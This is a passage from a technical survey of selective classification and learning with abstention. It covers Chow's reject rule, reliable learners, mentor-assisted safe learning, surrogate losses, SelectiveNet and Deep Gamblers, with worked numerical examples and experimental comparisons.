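One experiment tested a separate reject threshold for each class on remote-sensing images of farmland near Feltwell in England. The classifiers labeled 5,820 test pixels as sugar beets, stubble, bare soil, potatoes or carrots, using 15 measurements per pixel, six from optical bands and nine from radar channels. A search procedure started with thresholds so low that the classifier rejected nothing, then repeatedly raised whichever threshold gained the most accuracy per additional reject until it reached the permitted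 reject rate. Separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than a single threshold at reject rates up to 20%, both for a classifier using 21 nearest neighbors and for a small neural network.

The comparison is biased toward the new method because Fumera and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same test pixels they used to measure accuracy. Five thresholds can fit chance patterns in a sample better than one can. The experiment shows that better thresholds existed for those pixels, but not that a designer could have found them in advance. Class thresholds also treat two inputs alike if they receive the same answer with the same score, even if one answer is far more likely to be wrong.

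Many systems use a plug-in rule, which inserts estimated posteriors into Chow's formula. When an estimation error makes this rule choose wrongly between answering and rejecting, the extra expected loss is smaller than the estimation error itself. The true chance of error lies on one side of c and the estimate on the other, and the extra loss is the distance from the true chance to c. At c = 0.2, if the true chance of error is 0.21 and the estimate is 0.19, the system answers when it should reject, but this adds only 0.01 to the expected loss. If the true chance is 0.4 and the estimate is 0.05, answering adds 0.2.

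Herbei and Wegkamp analyzed plug-in rules for two classes in 2006 and showed that the total cost approaches Chow's minimum as the estimates improve. The speed depends on how accurate the estimates are and how many cases have posteriors close to the threshold. If most cases are clearly easy or clearly hard, moderately accurate estimates are enough. The result describes what happens as data accumulate and does not guarantee that a particular trained model is close to the minimum. *On discriminative learning of prediction uncertainty* (2019) states that the quality of a plug-in rule depends heavily on the estimated probabilities, and contrasts it with methods that learn when to reject without estimating probabilities first.

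### Fixing a cost, a risk or a coverage

The other number in Chow's rule, the cost c, can be as hard to obtain as the posteriors. It expresses the cost of a rejection as a fraction of the cost of an error, though the two may have nothing in common, such as an hour of a specialist's time and a missed diagnosis. It must also account for how the fallback handles the case, including the fallback's errors. A designer may find it easier to cap the selective risk, an approach that Pietraszek formalized in 2005, or to set a minimum coverage.

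In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved that these three specifications lead to essentially the same strategy. In each case, the designer can take the classifier that would be optimal without rejection and put a threshold on its conditional risk, which is the expected loss of its answer on a given input. When all errors carry the same loss, the conditional risk is 1 minus the largest posterior, as in Chow's rule. The machine answers below the threshold and rejects above it. Exactly at the threshold, it may have to choose randomly between answering and rejecting, with a fixed probability of each, as in Chow's overlapping classes.

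The hundred cases show where the specifications differ:

| Specification | Hard cases answered | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection costs 0.2 | None | 85% | 3.6% |
| Selective risk at most 5% | About 22%, chosen at random | 88.3% | 5.0% |
| Coverage at least 90% | One third, chosen at random | 90% | 5.7% |

The threshold on the conditional risk is c when the cost is fixed, but under a risk cap or a minimum coverage it depends on the whole mix of cases, and in practice designers set it from data. The threshold under a risk cap can be far above the cap. In the second row, the system keeps its average error rate at 5% while giving some answers with a 40% chance of being wrong, because the 60 easy cases bring the average down. Such a cap gives little protection to a patient with a hard scan. Chow's rule with c = 0.05 would withhold every answer with more than a 5% chance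 of error, but its coverage would be only 60%.

The proof also applies to any fixed classifier, even one that is not the best possible. The optimal rejector is still a threshold on the true conditional risk of that classifier's answers. Franc and colleagues point out that any score that ranks inputs in the same order as this risk is sufficient. A designer can therefore use an uncalibrated score, given enough labeled data to set the threshold for a risk cap or enough unlabeled data to set it for a coverage target.

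The three specifications also give different results when the mix of cases changes. Suppose a later batch of 100 cases has 50 easy, 20 middling and 30 hard ones. With c = 0.2, the machine rejects all 30 hard cases, so coverage drops to 70% and selective risk stays at 3.6%. A system that must keep coverage at 85% has to answer 15 of the hard cases, and its selective risk rises to 10%. A risk cap would require a new threshold, which the designer could not set reliably without labels from the new batch or probabilities that are still accurate for it.

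## Learners that are never wrong when they answer

Chow's rule risks an error whenever abstaining would have a higher expected loss. Chow's character reader made no errors, but it relied on known limits to printing defects. In the 1980s, learning theorists looked for a similar guarantee for programs that learn from examples. Such a program has no known limits to rely on, but its designer may know that the correct rule is on a list of candidates. The program can then avoid all errors by answering only when every candidate that fits the data gives the same answer, and abstaining otherwise.

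### Lessons that build on one another

Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, strengthened Valiant's 1984 model of learning, in which a learner receives random labeled examples and must find, with high probability, a rule that is right on most new inputs from the same source. Their learner produces a program that outputs "Yes", "No" or "I don't know", and they call the learner reliable if this program never gives a wrong "Yes" or "No". A learner whose program always outputs "I don't know" would be reliable, so they also require the learner to be useful, which means that with probability at least 1 − δ, its program outputs "I don't know" on at most a fraction ε of inputs.

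Their learner needs both properties because it builds complicated concepts from simpler ones. Valiant had given strong evidence that no efficient program can learn arbitrary logical formulas from examples alone, so Rivest and Sloan added a teacher who splits a concept into parts and teaches one part per lesson. Their example is a simplified US tax rule for who counts as a dependent. One lesson covers "my child or my parent", another covers "under 19 or in college", and later lessons combine these parts with conditions on income and support.

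In later lessons the teacher no longer labels the earlier parts, so the learner has to work them out with the rules it has already learned. An ordinary learner's rules are only approximately right, so it might classify an example as satisfying neither A nor B when the teacher has labeled it as satisfying both. Its training data for the new lesson would then contain errors, which could build up from lesson to lesson. A reliable learner can tell when it is unsure whether an example satisfies an earlier part, and skip that example. But a learner that was unsure about most examples would skip nearly all of them and learn nothing, so it must also be useful.

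Sloan recalls, in the acknowledgments of the doctoral thesis *Computational Learning Theory* (1989), being stuck on this problem until Rivest asked, "why not just keep all the possibilities for the right function?" For each part, the learner keeps every formula that fits the examples, a set known as the version space. The list is manageable because each part joins only two terms with "and" or "or". In the last lesson of the tax example, the list starts with at most 650 formulas. If all the surviving formulas agree on an input, their answer must be right, because the correct formula is one of them. If they disagree, the program outputs "I don't know". It can also identify the part that caused the disagreement, so the learner can ask the teacher for more help with that part.

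The number of examples the proof requires grows only polynomially with the size of the concept, but it is still far too large to be practical. In the tax example, the learner would need several million examples per lesson to have 99% confidence of abstaining on less than 1% of inputs, even though seven yes-or-no attributes can describe only 128 different people.

### Unanimity on a line

In the simplest version of the method, inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, all equally likely, and the correct answer is "yes" above some unknown threshold and "no" below it. Suppose the highest example labeled "no" is at 0.49 and the lowest labeled "yes" is at 0.51. Every threshold between these two points fits the data, and all of them give "no" below 0.49 and "yes" above 0.51. The learner therefore answers in those two regions and abstains in the gap.

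With m examples, the nearest example on each side of the true threshold is on average about 1/(m + 1) away. The learner therefore abstains on a share of inputs that averages about

2 / (m + 1)

The unanimity rule abstains on 2% of inputs after 99 examples and on 0.2% after 999. A learner that always answered, using the middle of the gap as its threshold, would get about 0.5% of inputs wrong after 99 examples, so the unanimity rule withholds about four answers for each error it prevents.

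The learner makes no errors, no matter where new inputs come from. If every later input fell between 0.49 and 0.51, it would answer none of them and so still make no errors. Only its coverage depends on new inputs resembling the old ones. Later work on arbitrary test inputs also uses this property.

The guarantee depends on correct labels. Suppose the example at 0.51 is wrongly labeled "no" and the next "yes" is at 0.52. All the surviving thresholds lie between 0.51 and 0.52, so the learner answers "no" at 0.505, where the answer may be "yes". A wrong label far from the boundary does less damage, because no threshold fits the data and the learner can detect the problem. Rivest and Sloan note that their procedure can be adapted to tolerate some noise, though with a somewhat weaker guarantee.

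The correct rule must also be on the list. Suppose the right answer changes back to "no" above 0.995, which no rule on the list allows. There is a 61% chance that none of the 99 examples falls in that region, and the learner then wrongly answers "yes" to every input there because all the remaining candidates agree.

### Coverage that grows and coverage that stays at zero

In 2010, El-Yaniv and Wiener analyzed the unanimity rule in general and proved that no other rule that guarantees zero errors can answer more inputs. If another rule answers "yes" to an input on which two surviving candidates disagree, its answer could be wrong, because the candidate that answers "no" fits the training data equally well and could be the correct one.

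For a list of F candidates and m examples, they showed that with probability at least 1 − δ,

coverage ≥ 1 − (F ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

With 100 candidates and 10,000 examples, the formula guarantees with 95% confidence that the learner answers at least 99.3% of inputs. With a million candidates, it needs about 700,000 examples before it guarantees any coverage. A learner that may make errors needs only about 1,700 examples for an error rate below 1%, because its requirement grows with the logarithm of F. El-Yaniv and Wiener also constructed problems in which the unanimity rule does need a number of examples proportional to F.

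Many useful lists are infinite, such as all the straight lines that could separate two classes in a plane. Coverage can then stay at zero however many examples the learner sees. In El-Yaniv and Wiener's example, the two classes lie on two arcs that bulge toward each other. The lines that fit the data all agree on the polygon whose corners are the training examples of one class, but every new point on that arc lies just outside the polygon. Some line that fits the data therefore puts the new point in the other class, and the learner must abstain. A learner that chose one of these lines would soon be right almost every time.

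Coverage does approach 1 when the inputs come from a mixture of Gaussian distributions, even if the learner does not know their shapes or positions. A few outlying examples then determine which lines remain consistent with the data, and the number of such examples grows only as a power of the logarithm of m. On the arcs, every example rules out some line that all the other examples allow.

For linear classifiers, the rule is easy to apply to a single input. The program adds the input to the training data, first with one label and then with the other, and checks each time whether a line can still separate the classes. It abstains if a line can separate them both times. El-Yaniv and Wiener also used this check to improve the common practice of rejecting inputs close to the separating line. Some of those inputs have only one possible label, so answering them raises coverage without adding errors.

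### Matching the best classifier when data are noisy

When identical inputs can have different labels, no learner can guarantee zero errors. *Agnostic Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2011) describes a learner with a weaker guarantee. With high probability, every answer it gives matches that of the best classifier on its list of candidates, which may itself be wrong.

The learner can no longer discard a candidate classifier for a single wrong answer, since the label may be wrong instead. It keeps every candidate whose training error is within a set margin of the lowest, and answers only when they all agree. The margin must be wide enough to include the best classifier despite chance variation in the training data. For thresholds on a line at 95% confidence, the formula for this margin gives about 23 percentage points with 10,000 examples and 2.6 points with a million.

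Coverage then depends on how much the remaining candidates disagree. El-Yaniv and Wiener measure this with the disagreement coefficient, which Hanneke had introduced for active learning, where a program chooses which examples to have labeled. For each value of r, the calculation considers all candidates that differ from the best one on at most a share r of inputs. It divides the share of inputs on which at least two of these candidates disagree by r. The coefficient is the largest value of this ratio over all r.

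For thresholds on a line with uniform inputs, these candidates lie within r on either side of the best threshold. They disagree on a stretch of length 2r, so the coefficient is 2. On the two arcs, a line can cut off a tiny piece of an arc at any point. Each such line differs from the best one on very few inputs, but together they disagree on almost every input, so the coefficient is infinite. *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification* points out that many other problems also have an infinite coefficient, although coverage can still approach 1 if the ratio grows slowly enough as r shrinks.

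The theorem also requires that candidates with nearly the lowest error give nearly the same answers as the best one. Suppose two candidates tie for the lowest error but disagree on 30% of inputs. More data will never eliminate either, so the learner will always abstain on that 30%.

El-Yaniv and Wiener apply the idea by retraining the classifier while forcing it to give the opposite answer on the input in question. If the training error hardly rises, the data provide little evidence about that input, and the program should reject it. They call the rise in training error the "disbelief index". Computing it exactly is too slow, so they approximate it with support vector machines, a standard method for finding a line that separates two classes.

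They tested the index on six medical datasets, using 100 training examples in each of 500 repetitions. It ranked inputs better than distance from the separating line on five datasets and about equally well on the sixth. On the Pima diabetes data, the distance method never brought the error rate below 8%, while the index brought it to zero as rejections increased. These results come from the ranking alone, without the theorem's guarantee. With 100 examples, the margin in the theorem exceeds 100 percentage points, so the guaranteed version would reject everything.

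### Counting the don't-knows

The learners described so far finish training before they answer. In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) considered a learner that must answer while it learns. Inputs arrive one at a time, in an order that an adversary may choose. The learner either gives an accurate answer or says "I don't know", in which case it sees the correct output, possibly with noise. A single inaccurate answer makes the run a failure, and the probability of failure must stay below δ. The number of "I don't know" responses must also stay below a fixed limit, however long the run lasts.

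Li and colleagues wanted this for programs that explore. In their example, a program repeatedly chooses among three routes through a network and must learn what each road costs. It starts with the route that has the fewest roads, which costs 13. A standard fit to the observed costs predicts 14 for each of the other routes, so the program never tries them, although one actually costs 12. A learner that tracks what the data determine would find that one alternative must cost more than 13, while the cost of the other is still unknown. It would then try the unknown route and find that it has the lowest cost. Here "I don't know" leads the program to try an unfamiliar option, whereas a reject in a reading machine prevents it from acting on an unfamiliar input.

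The unanimity rule works in this setting too. Each time the learner says "I don't know", it is told the answer, which eliminates at least one candidate, so a learner with F candidates says it at most F − 1 times. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar where one patron always starts a fight unless another patron, a peacemaker, is also present. With ten patrons there are 90 possible pairs, so the owner says "I don't know" at most 89 times. An owner who instead memorized the outcome for each possible group could say it 1,024 times.

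This limit assumes noise-free observations. The method needs 738 don't-knows to estimate a coin's chance of landing heads to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, compared with one if the learner could observe the chance directly. If the correct rule is not on the list, the learner must still keep to its limit on don't-knows, but its answers may be wrong.

A ban on errors can also make an easy problem almost impossible. Suppose that exactly one of about a million possible inputs has the answer "yes". A learner that answers "no" until it is corrected makes one mistake, and by then it has learned the rule. A learner that is not allowed to make mistakes might have to output "I don't know" about a million times before it finds the exception.

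Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, therefore allowed the learner k mistakes. Their learner sees the correct answer after every input, and counts how many surviving candidates favor each answer. If the minority is large, it says "I don't know", because the correct answer will eliminate many candidates either way. If the minority is small, it gives the majority's answer. Should that be a mistake, only the small minority survives, and the learner has few candidates left to sort out. The number of don't-knows is at most

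(k + 1) · F^(1/(k + 1))

For a million candidates, the limits are:

| Mistakes allowed | Don't-knows at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 3 | 126 |
| 5 | 60 |
| 20 | 0 |

The last row needs no don't-knows because the learner can always follow the majority, and each mistake then eliminates at least half of the candidates. The method is slow for long lists because it counts every candidate's vote. Sayedi and colleagues found efficient versions for two kinds of rule, one of which outputs "yes" if an input has any of certain features. With n possible features, their learner for this kind makes at most n/2 mistakes, and its mistakes and don't-knows together never exceed n.

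*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) studies a stream of random inputs into which an adversary inserts inputs of its own. The learner can abstain on an inserted input without penalty, but abstaining on a genuine one counts as an error, tallied separately from wrong answers. Over T inputs, and for any α between 0 and 1, some adversary can force every learner into either on the order of T^α wrong answers or on the order of T^(1−α) abstentions on genuine inputs. With α = 1/2 and a million inputs, either number is on the order of a thousand.

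### Asking a mentor before an irreversible mistake

Accepting one mistake to avoid a million "don't know" answers is a bad trade if the mistake is a car crash. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) considers an agent whose every action carries some chance of irreparable harm. The agent never observes these chances, but it can ask a mentor to show it the right action. The goal is for the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run to approach the mentor's as the run gets longer, while the share of steps on which it asks for help falls toward zero.

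They first prove that this is impossible in general. Their construction divides the inputs into many small sections, each with its own safe action, so asking about one section gives the agent no information about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections remain unexplored, and the agent guesses wrong on about 450,000 steps. If each wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, the agent has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of getting through the run, while the mentor would be certain to get through.

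The agent can succeed under two further assumptions. First, the mentor's policy must belong to a known class that a program could learn if mistakes were harmless. Second, the mentor's action in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar situations, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. Their algorithm limits how often it is wrong by running an ordinary learner that asks the mentor for help at random times. Before acting, it also finds the most similar past situation in which the mentor took the same action, and asks for help if that situation is too different from the current one. This check limits the harm from each remaining mistake, so the algorithm does not need to avoid mistakes altogether.

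Without local generalization, any departure from the mentor's action could be fatal, so the agent would have to make no mistakes. Plaut and colleagues prove that this can be impossible if the agent asks few questions, even when the policy is learnable. The agent also learns to be only about as safe as its mentor. The researchers suggest that if a high-stakes application has no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application.

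Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the result to agents whose actions permanently change their situation. Suppose one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent on its own cannot tell which is which without trying one, and then it cannot go back. Under similar assumptions, the same kind of algorithm with a mentor earns nearly as much per step over a long run as the mentor would, while the share of steps on which it asks for help falls toward zero.

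That share can fall very slowly. If n numbers describe each situation, the limit on questions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constant factors, the limit for a million steps is about 32,000 questions when n = 1, 530,000 when n = 10 and 930,000 when n = 100. The algorithm must also measure exactly how similar two situations are, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

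*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor and lets the agent abstain by taking no action. If every input is far from anything familiar, the agent cannot safely find out when acting would be beneficial, and its average loss compared with the best policy may not shrink. When inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, a cautious algorithm can bring that loss toward zero by learning only where it can guarantee that a mistake would not be catastrophic.

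## Training the classifier and the rejector together

Other researchers accepted some errors and kept Chow's fixed penalty for each rejection. They asked whether a program should account for that penalty during training, instead of applying a threshold to a finished classifier.

One argument for training the classifier and the rejector together is that the program would not need exact probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2021) points out that if the rejection cost is 0.2, a program following Chow's rule answers both when the largest posterior is 0.88 and when it is 0.96. The program only has to learn whether the largest posterior exceeds 0.8.

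Joint training also lets the predictor concentrate on the cases it will answer. In *SelectiveNet*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) imagine an exam with ten questions on ten topics, of which each student must answer five. Bob studies all ten topics and Alice only the easiest five, so Alice should get the higher grade. But the analogy depends on hard topics taking study time away from easy ones, and a large network may not face that tradeoff. Joint training also takes more work. Hendrickx and colleagues note that it requires detailed knowledge of the predictor and sometimes a new learning algorithm.

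### A loss with an extra bend

The natural objective is to minimize the total loss on the training data, counting 1 for each error and c for each rejection. This total changes only in jumps. Suppose a classifier computes a score f(x), answers "yes" above 0.5 and "no" below −0.5, and rejects in between. If an input labeled "yes" has a score of −2, raising the score to −1.9 leaves the loss unchanged. The loss therefore can't guide training methods that improve a model through many small adjustments. For most kinds of classifier, there is no known efficient method for minimizing it directly.

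A surrogate loss replaces the jumps with a function that falls gradually as the score improves. Support vector machines use the hinge loss. Let y be +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", and let z = y × f(x), which is positive when the score is on the correct side. The hinge loss is 1 − z when z is below 1, and zero otherwise. It is convex, so a computer can minimise it without getting stuck in a local minimum. But at its minimum every score is +1 or −1, whether the posterior is 0.6 or 0.99, so the size of the score does not indicate confidence.

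Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008), in *Classification with a Reject Option using a Hinge Loss*, added a second bend at zero:

φ(z) = 1 − az if z < 0

φ(z) = 1 − z if 0 ≤ z < 1

φ(z) = 0 if z ≥ 1

where a = (1 − c)/c. At c = 0.2 the slope a is 4, so a score of +1 on an input labeled "no" has a loss of 5. If the posterior for "yes" is 0.6, a score of +1 has an expected loss of 0.4 × 5 = 2. A score of zero has a loss of 1 whatever the label, so zero is the better choice and the classifier rejects. If the posterior is 0.9, the expected loss at +1 is only 0.5, and the classifier should answer. The two choices are equal at a posterior of 0.8, which is Chow's threshold. With the ordinary hinge loss, a score of +1 has an expected loss of 0.8 even at a posterior of 0.6, so it always beats zero.

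Bartlett and Wegkamp proved that Chow's rule, written as scores of +1, 0 and −1, minimises the expected value of this surrogate. This property is called consistency. They also limited the damage from imperfect training. If the classifier rejects whenever its score is between −1/2 and 1/2, then

true cost − lowest possible true cost ≤ 2c × (surrogate loss − lowest possible surrogate loss)

At c = 0.2, a classifier whose surrogate loss is within 0.05 of the minimum has a true cost within 0.02 of the minimum. Both minimums are over all possible functions, so a program that can only draw straight lines may stay far above the minimum surrogate loss, and the bound then guarantees little. The designer must also know c before training. For a medical diagnosis, Bartlett and Wegkamp suggest deriving it from the cost of further tests and the delay in treatment.

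*Support Vector Machines with a Reject Option* (Grandvalet, Rakotomamonjy and colleagues, 2008) derived a similar loss that focuses on estimating probabilities near Chow's two thresholds, c and 1 − c, where small differences affect the decision.

### When the score cannot locate the hard cases

In all these methods the rejector is still a threshold on the predictor's score. In *Learning with Rejection* (2016), Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri argued that this can be too restrictive and gave an example with inputs on a line. In this version, with numbers added, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 10. The labels are random below 2, always "no" from 2 to 6, and always "yes" above 6. The predictor can only choose a cut-off, and the best is 6, with the score x − 6.

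The predictor gets half of the inputs below 2 wrong, or 10% of all inputs. These inputs are the farthest from the cut-off, so their scores suggest the greatest confidence, and a threshold on the size of the score would have to reject everything between 2 and 10 before it reached them. At c = 0.2, such a threshold does best by rejecting nothing, for an average loss of 0.1 per input. A separate rejector that withholds answers below 2 reduces this to 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The example shows a weakness of simple predictors rather than of Chow's rule, because an ordinary threshold would also find this region if the predictor could represent the true posteriors.

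Cortes and colleagues accordingly train two functions, a predictor h and a rejector r, which may come from different families. The model answers when r(x) is positive. One of their surrogate losses is

max{0, 1 + ½(r(x) − y × h(x)), c × (1 − r(x)/(1 − 2c))}

The middle term is large when the rejector accepts an input that the classifier misclassifies. The last term grows as r(x) falls, which penalizes rejection. This loss is convex too, and minimizing it over all possible functions gives the same decisions as Chow's rule.

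They compared this method with Bartlett and Wegkamp's on seven small datasets, at c = 0.25. The total cost was significantly lower on five of them. They also adjusted the older method's threshold until both methods rejected the same share of inputs. On those five datasets, the error rates among answered cases were:

| Dataset | Share rejected | Threshold on the score | Separate rejector |
|---|---|---|---|
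| Cod | 2.4% | 18.6% | 9.2% |
| Skin | 5.2% | 13.5% | 3.0% |
| Banknote | 3.6% | 4.4% | 2.1% |
| Haberman | 43.9% | 25.2% | 10.2% |
| Pima | 70.0% | 11.2% | 4.3% |

The other two results are less useful. On the liver data, the separate rejector withheld 98% of the answers. On the Australian data, the older method had an error rate of 8.1% with 13.6% of cases rejected. Raising its threshold to reject 17.2% could have increased the error rate to at most about 8.5%, since rejecting more cases cannot create errors, but the paper reports 34.9%. The experiments also don't include a comparison with a plain threshold on estimated probabilities or show how much of the gain comes from a better predictor.

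Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, in *Boosting with Abstention*, applied the same idea to boosting, which combines many simple classifiers. Each round adds a simple classifier together with a simple abstention function.

### More than two classes

Separate rejectors proved difficult to extend to many classes. According to Charoenphakdee and colleagues, Ni and colleagues argued in 2019 that the direct extension was not consistent and that a threshold on an ordinary network could work better than it in practice.

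Charoenphakdee and colleagues instead train one yes-or-no classifier per class, with unequal costs for its two kinds of error. A false "yes" costs 1 − c and a false "no" costs c. At c = 0.2, if the posterior of a class is p, answering "yes" has an expected cost of 0.8 × (1 − p) and answering "no" has an expected cost of 0.2 × p. "Yes" is cheaper only when p exceeds 0.8, so each classifier learns which side of Chow's threshold its class is on. With a score g for each class and an ordinary two-class surrogate φ, the loss for an example of class y is

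c × φ(g_y) + (1 − c) × (sum of φ(−g_k) over all other classes k)

The model answers if exactly one classifier outputs "yes", and otherwise rejects. Perfect classifiers would never output more than one "yes", because c is below 0.5 and two classes cannot both have posteriors above 0.5. In practice, more than one classifier can output "yes" because training is imperfect.

The combined loss is consistent exactly when φ is consistent for ordinary two-class classification, so φ can be a loss that is unsuitable for estimating probabilities but robust to wrong labels. One example is the sigmoid loss, a smoothed version of the error count. When Charoenphakdee and colleagues flipped a quarter of the training labels, the sigmoid version had the lowest cost in most comparisons. With clean labels and many classes, the ordinary network's cost hardly changed as c varied from 0.1 to 0.4, because the network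 was so overconfident, even after temperature scaling, that it rarely rejected ambiguous inputs. Its scores might still have ranked the inputs well, but fixing the threshold at 1 − c does not test this.

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) returned to separate rejectors, and Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, collects the resulting theory. It includes consistent surrogates for a separate predictor and rejector with many classes, which Ni and colleagues had left as an open problem. Its guarantees, called H-consistency bounds, apply to the family H of models that a designer actually uses, such as linear classifiers or a particular kind of network. Roughly, they have the form

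true cost − lowest true cost in H ≤ Γ(surrogate loss − lowest surrogate loss in H)

where Γ is an increasing function that is zero at zero. The full statement adds a correction to each side. This correction measures how far the best single model in H falls short of choosing the best output for every input separately. Unlike plain consistency, the bound holds for a model that has not reached the minimum. It does not show how close training will get, or that the best model in H is good.

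Mao also proves such bounds for two-stage training. A designer first trains the predictor with cross-entropy, the usual loss for neural networks, and then trains a rejector for that fixed predictor. The two-stage methods performed very well in Mao's experiments on three image datasets, so a learned rejector doesn't always require joint training.

### A network with a selection head

Rabanser describes SelectiveNet as the first network whose architecture was changed specifically for selective classification. A shared body processes the image and passes the result to three output layers, or heads. The prediction head chooses a class. The selection head produces a number between 0 and 1 that weights the image's contribution to the training loss. The auxiliary head also predicts the class, but only during training.

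The designer sets a target coverage instead of a rejection cost. The loss for the first two heads is

selective risk + 32 × (shortfall in coverage)²

where the shortfall is zero if coverage is at or above the target. With a target of 0.8 and a coverage of 0.7, the penalty is 32 × 0.1² = 0.32. Without it, the selection head could reduce the loss by rejecting almost everything. The total loss is the average of this loss and the auxiliary head's ordinary loss over all images. Without the auxiliary head, the network would start concentrating on part of the training set before it had learned useful features, and might choose the wrong part.

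The penalty does not guarantee the target coverage on new images. A SelectiveNet trained for 75% coverage answered 80.2% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Geifman and El-Yaniv corrected this by resetting the selection threshold using separate images, which need no labels. By their formula, 5,000 such images are enough to keep coverage within about two percentage points of the target with 95% confidence.

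### Abstention as an extra class

Each target coverage requires its own SelectiveNet, at least in the original design. Ziyin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, train one network for all coverages by adding abstention as an extra class. They treat classification as a horse race in which a gambler divides a stake among the horses and may keep some back. Money on the winning horse pays o times the stake, and money held back keeps its value. If the network gives probability p_y to the correct class and p₀ to abstention, its loss is

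−log(o × p_y + p₀)

The payoff o must be between 1 and the number of classes, because the gambler should never bet if o is lower and never hold money back if o is higher.

Suppose there are ten classes and o = 2. If the largest posterior is 0.9, the best strategy is to bet 0.8 of the stake on that class and hold back 0.2. If it is 0.6, the best strategy is to bet 0.2 and hold back 0.8, and if it is 0.5 or less, to hold back everything. Above 0.5, the share held back is twice the chance of error, so it ranks inputs exactly as the largest posterior does. With perfect probabilities, the extra class would add no information. Ziyin and colleagues acknowledge that one can calculate the best abstention score from the class probabilities without training for it, but they argue that the real benefit of their loss is a better internal representation of the images.

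Low payoffs made training unstable. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with a payoff o below 6.3 learned to abstain on every input unless they were first trained with the ordinary loss for 100 passes through the data. The best network used o = 2.2 and needed this initial training.

At matched coverage on CIFAR-10, the error rates among answered images were:

| Coverage | Ordinary network with threshold | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers |
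|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79% | 6.79% | 6.12% |
| 95% | 4.55% | 4.16% | 3.49% |
| 90% | 2.89% | 2.43% | 2.19% |
| 80% | 1.05% | 0.86% | 0.66% |
| 70% | 0.42% | 0.32% | 0.43% |

The ordinary network's confidence score is its largest class probability, known as the softmax response. Both trained methods do better at most coverages, but the differences are small in absolute terms. At 70% coverage, each network answers 7,000 of the 10,000 test images. The ordinary network gets about 29 of them wrong and SelectiveNet about 22. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the three error rates at 95% coverage are almost identical, at 1.39%, 1.40% and 1.36%.

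Deep Gamblers makes fewer errors even at 100% coverage, where no method rejects anything, so part of its advantage is a better classifier. At 90% coverage, its error rate is 36% of its rate at full coverage. SelectiveNet's is also 36% of the 6.79% starting point, and the ordinary network's is 43%. Ziyin and colleagues took the other methods' results from the SelectiveNet paper and chose their own network from about 40 values of o using validation accuracy, which may account for some of the difference.

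SelectiveNet's results also only partly support the argument from the exam. At 80% coverage, the network trained for 90% had a slightly lower error rate than the one trained for 80%, 0.79% against 0.86%, though the difference was within the margin of error. If specialising mattered, the network trained for 80% should have done best. Specialising seemed to help more when the coverages were further apart. At 70%, the network trained for 90% had an error rate of 0.51%, compared with 0.32% for the one trained for 70%.

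### Discarding the trained rejector

In 2023, Feng and colleagues separated the effect of the selection mechanism from that of the classifier. They took networks trained with SelectiveNet, Deep Gamblers and a third method, ignored the trained selection mechanisms, and ranked inputs by the classifier's largest class probability. This gave lower error rates than the trained mechanisms at every coverage on every dataset they tested, without extra computation. The methods' special losses had, however, produced better classifiers.

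The third method, from *Self-Adaptive Training* (2020), also has an abstention class. During training, it keeps a running average of the probability that the network gives to each example's label. If the average stays low, the loss increasingly rewards abstaining on that example. This trains the abstention class more directly than the payoff in Deep Gamblers does, but Feng and colleagues still got better results by ignoring that class.

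A likely reason is that large networks make few errors on their training data, so a selection head sees few examples of the errors it should catch. Networks can behave quite differently on training and test data. In the SelectiveNet experiments, when Geifman and El-Yaniv set an ordinary network's threshold to give 75% coverage on the training images, it answered only 64% of the test images. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes methods that avoid relying on training errors by training the classifier on half of the data and using the other half to learn where it makes mistakes, though this leaves the classifier with half as many examples to learn from.

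Feng and colleagues also added a term to the loss that favours more decisive class probabilities, which improved the results further. The 2024 benchmark includes a network that is trained with SelectiveNet's loss and this extra term, but selects inputs by its largest class probability. Joint training still serves to improve the classifier, while rejection is again done with a threshold.

Cortes and colleagues' argument still applies when the predictor is too simple to represent where it fails, as when a hospital wants a short scoring rule that doctors can check by hand. A separate rejector can then find errors that no threshold on the score would catch, and two-stage training is enough to produce one. For a large network that can estimate its own class probabilities, a threshold on those probabilities is the baseline that any trained rejector has to beat, given Feng and colleagues' results.

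## Confidence thresholds and guaranteed error rates in neural networks

Engineers were putting thresholds on the outputs of neural networks three decades before SelectiveNet. In the late 1980s, a group at AT&T Bell Laboratories built networks to read handwritten Zip code digits from envelopes that had passed through the Buffalo post office. In the 1988 conference paper *Neural Network Recognizer for Hand-Written Zip Code Digits*, Denker, Gardner and colleagues explained that the network should reject some digits because the Post Office could find the destination of an unread envelope by other means. This was costly, but much less so than sending the envelope to the wrong place. They measured confidence by comparing the network's most active output with the second most active.

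LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, argued that users care less about the raw error rate than about how many rejects it takes to reach a given accuracy. The group reported what share of the test digits each network had to reject to get 1% error on the rest:

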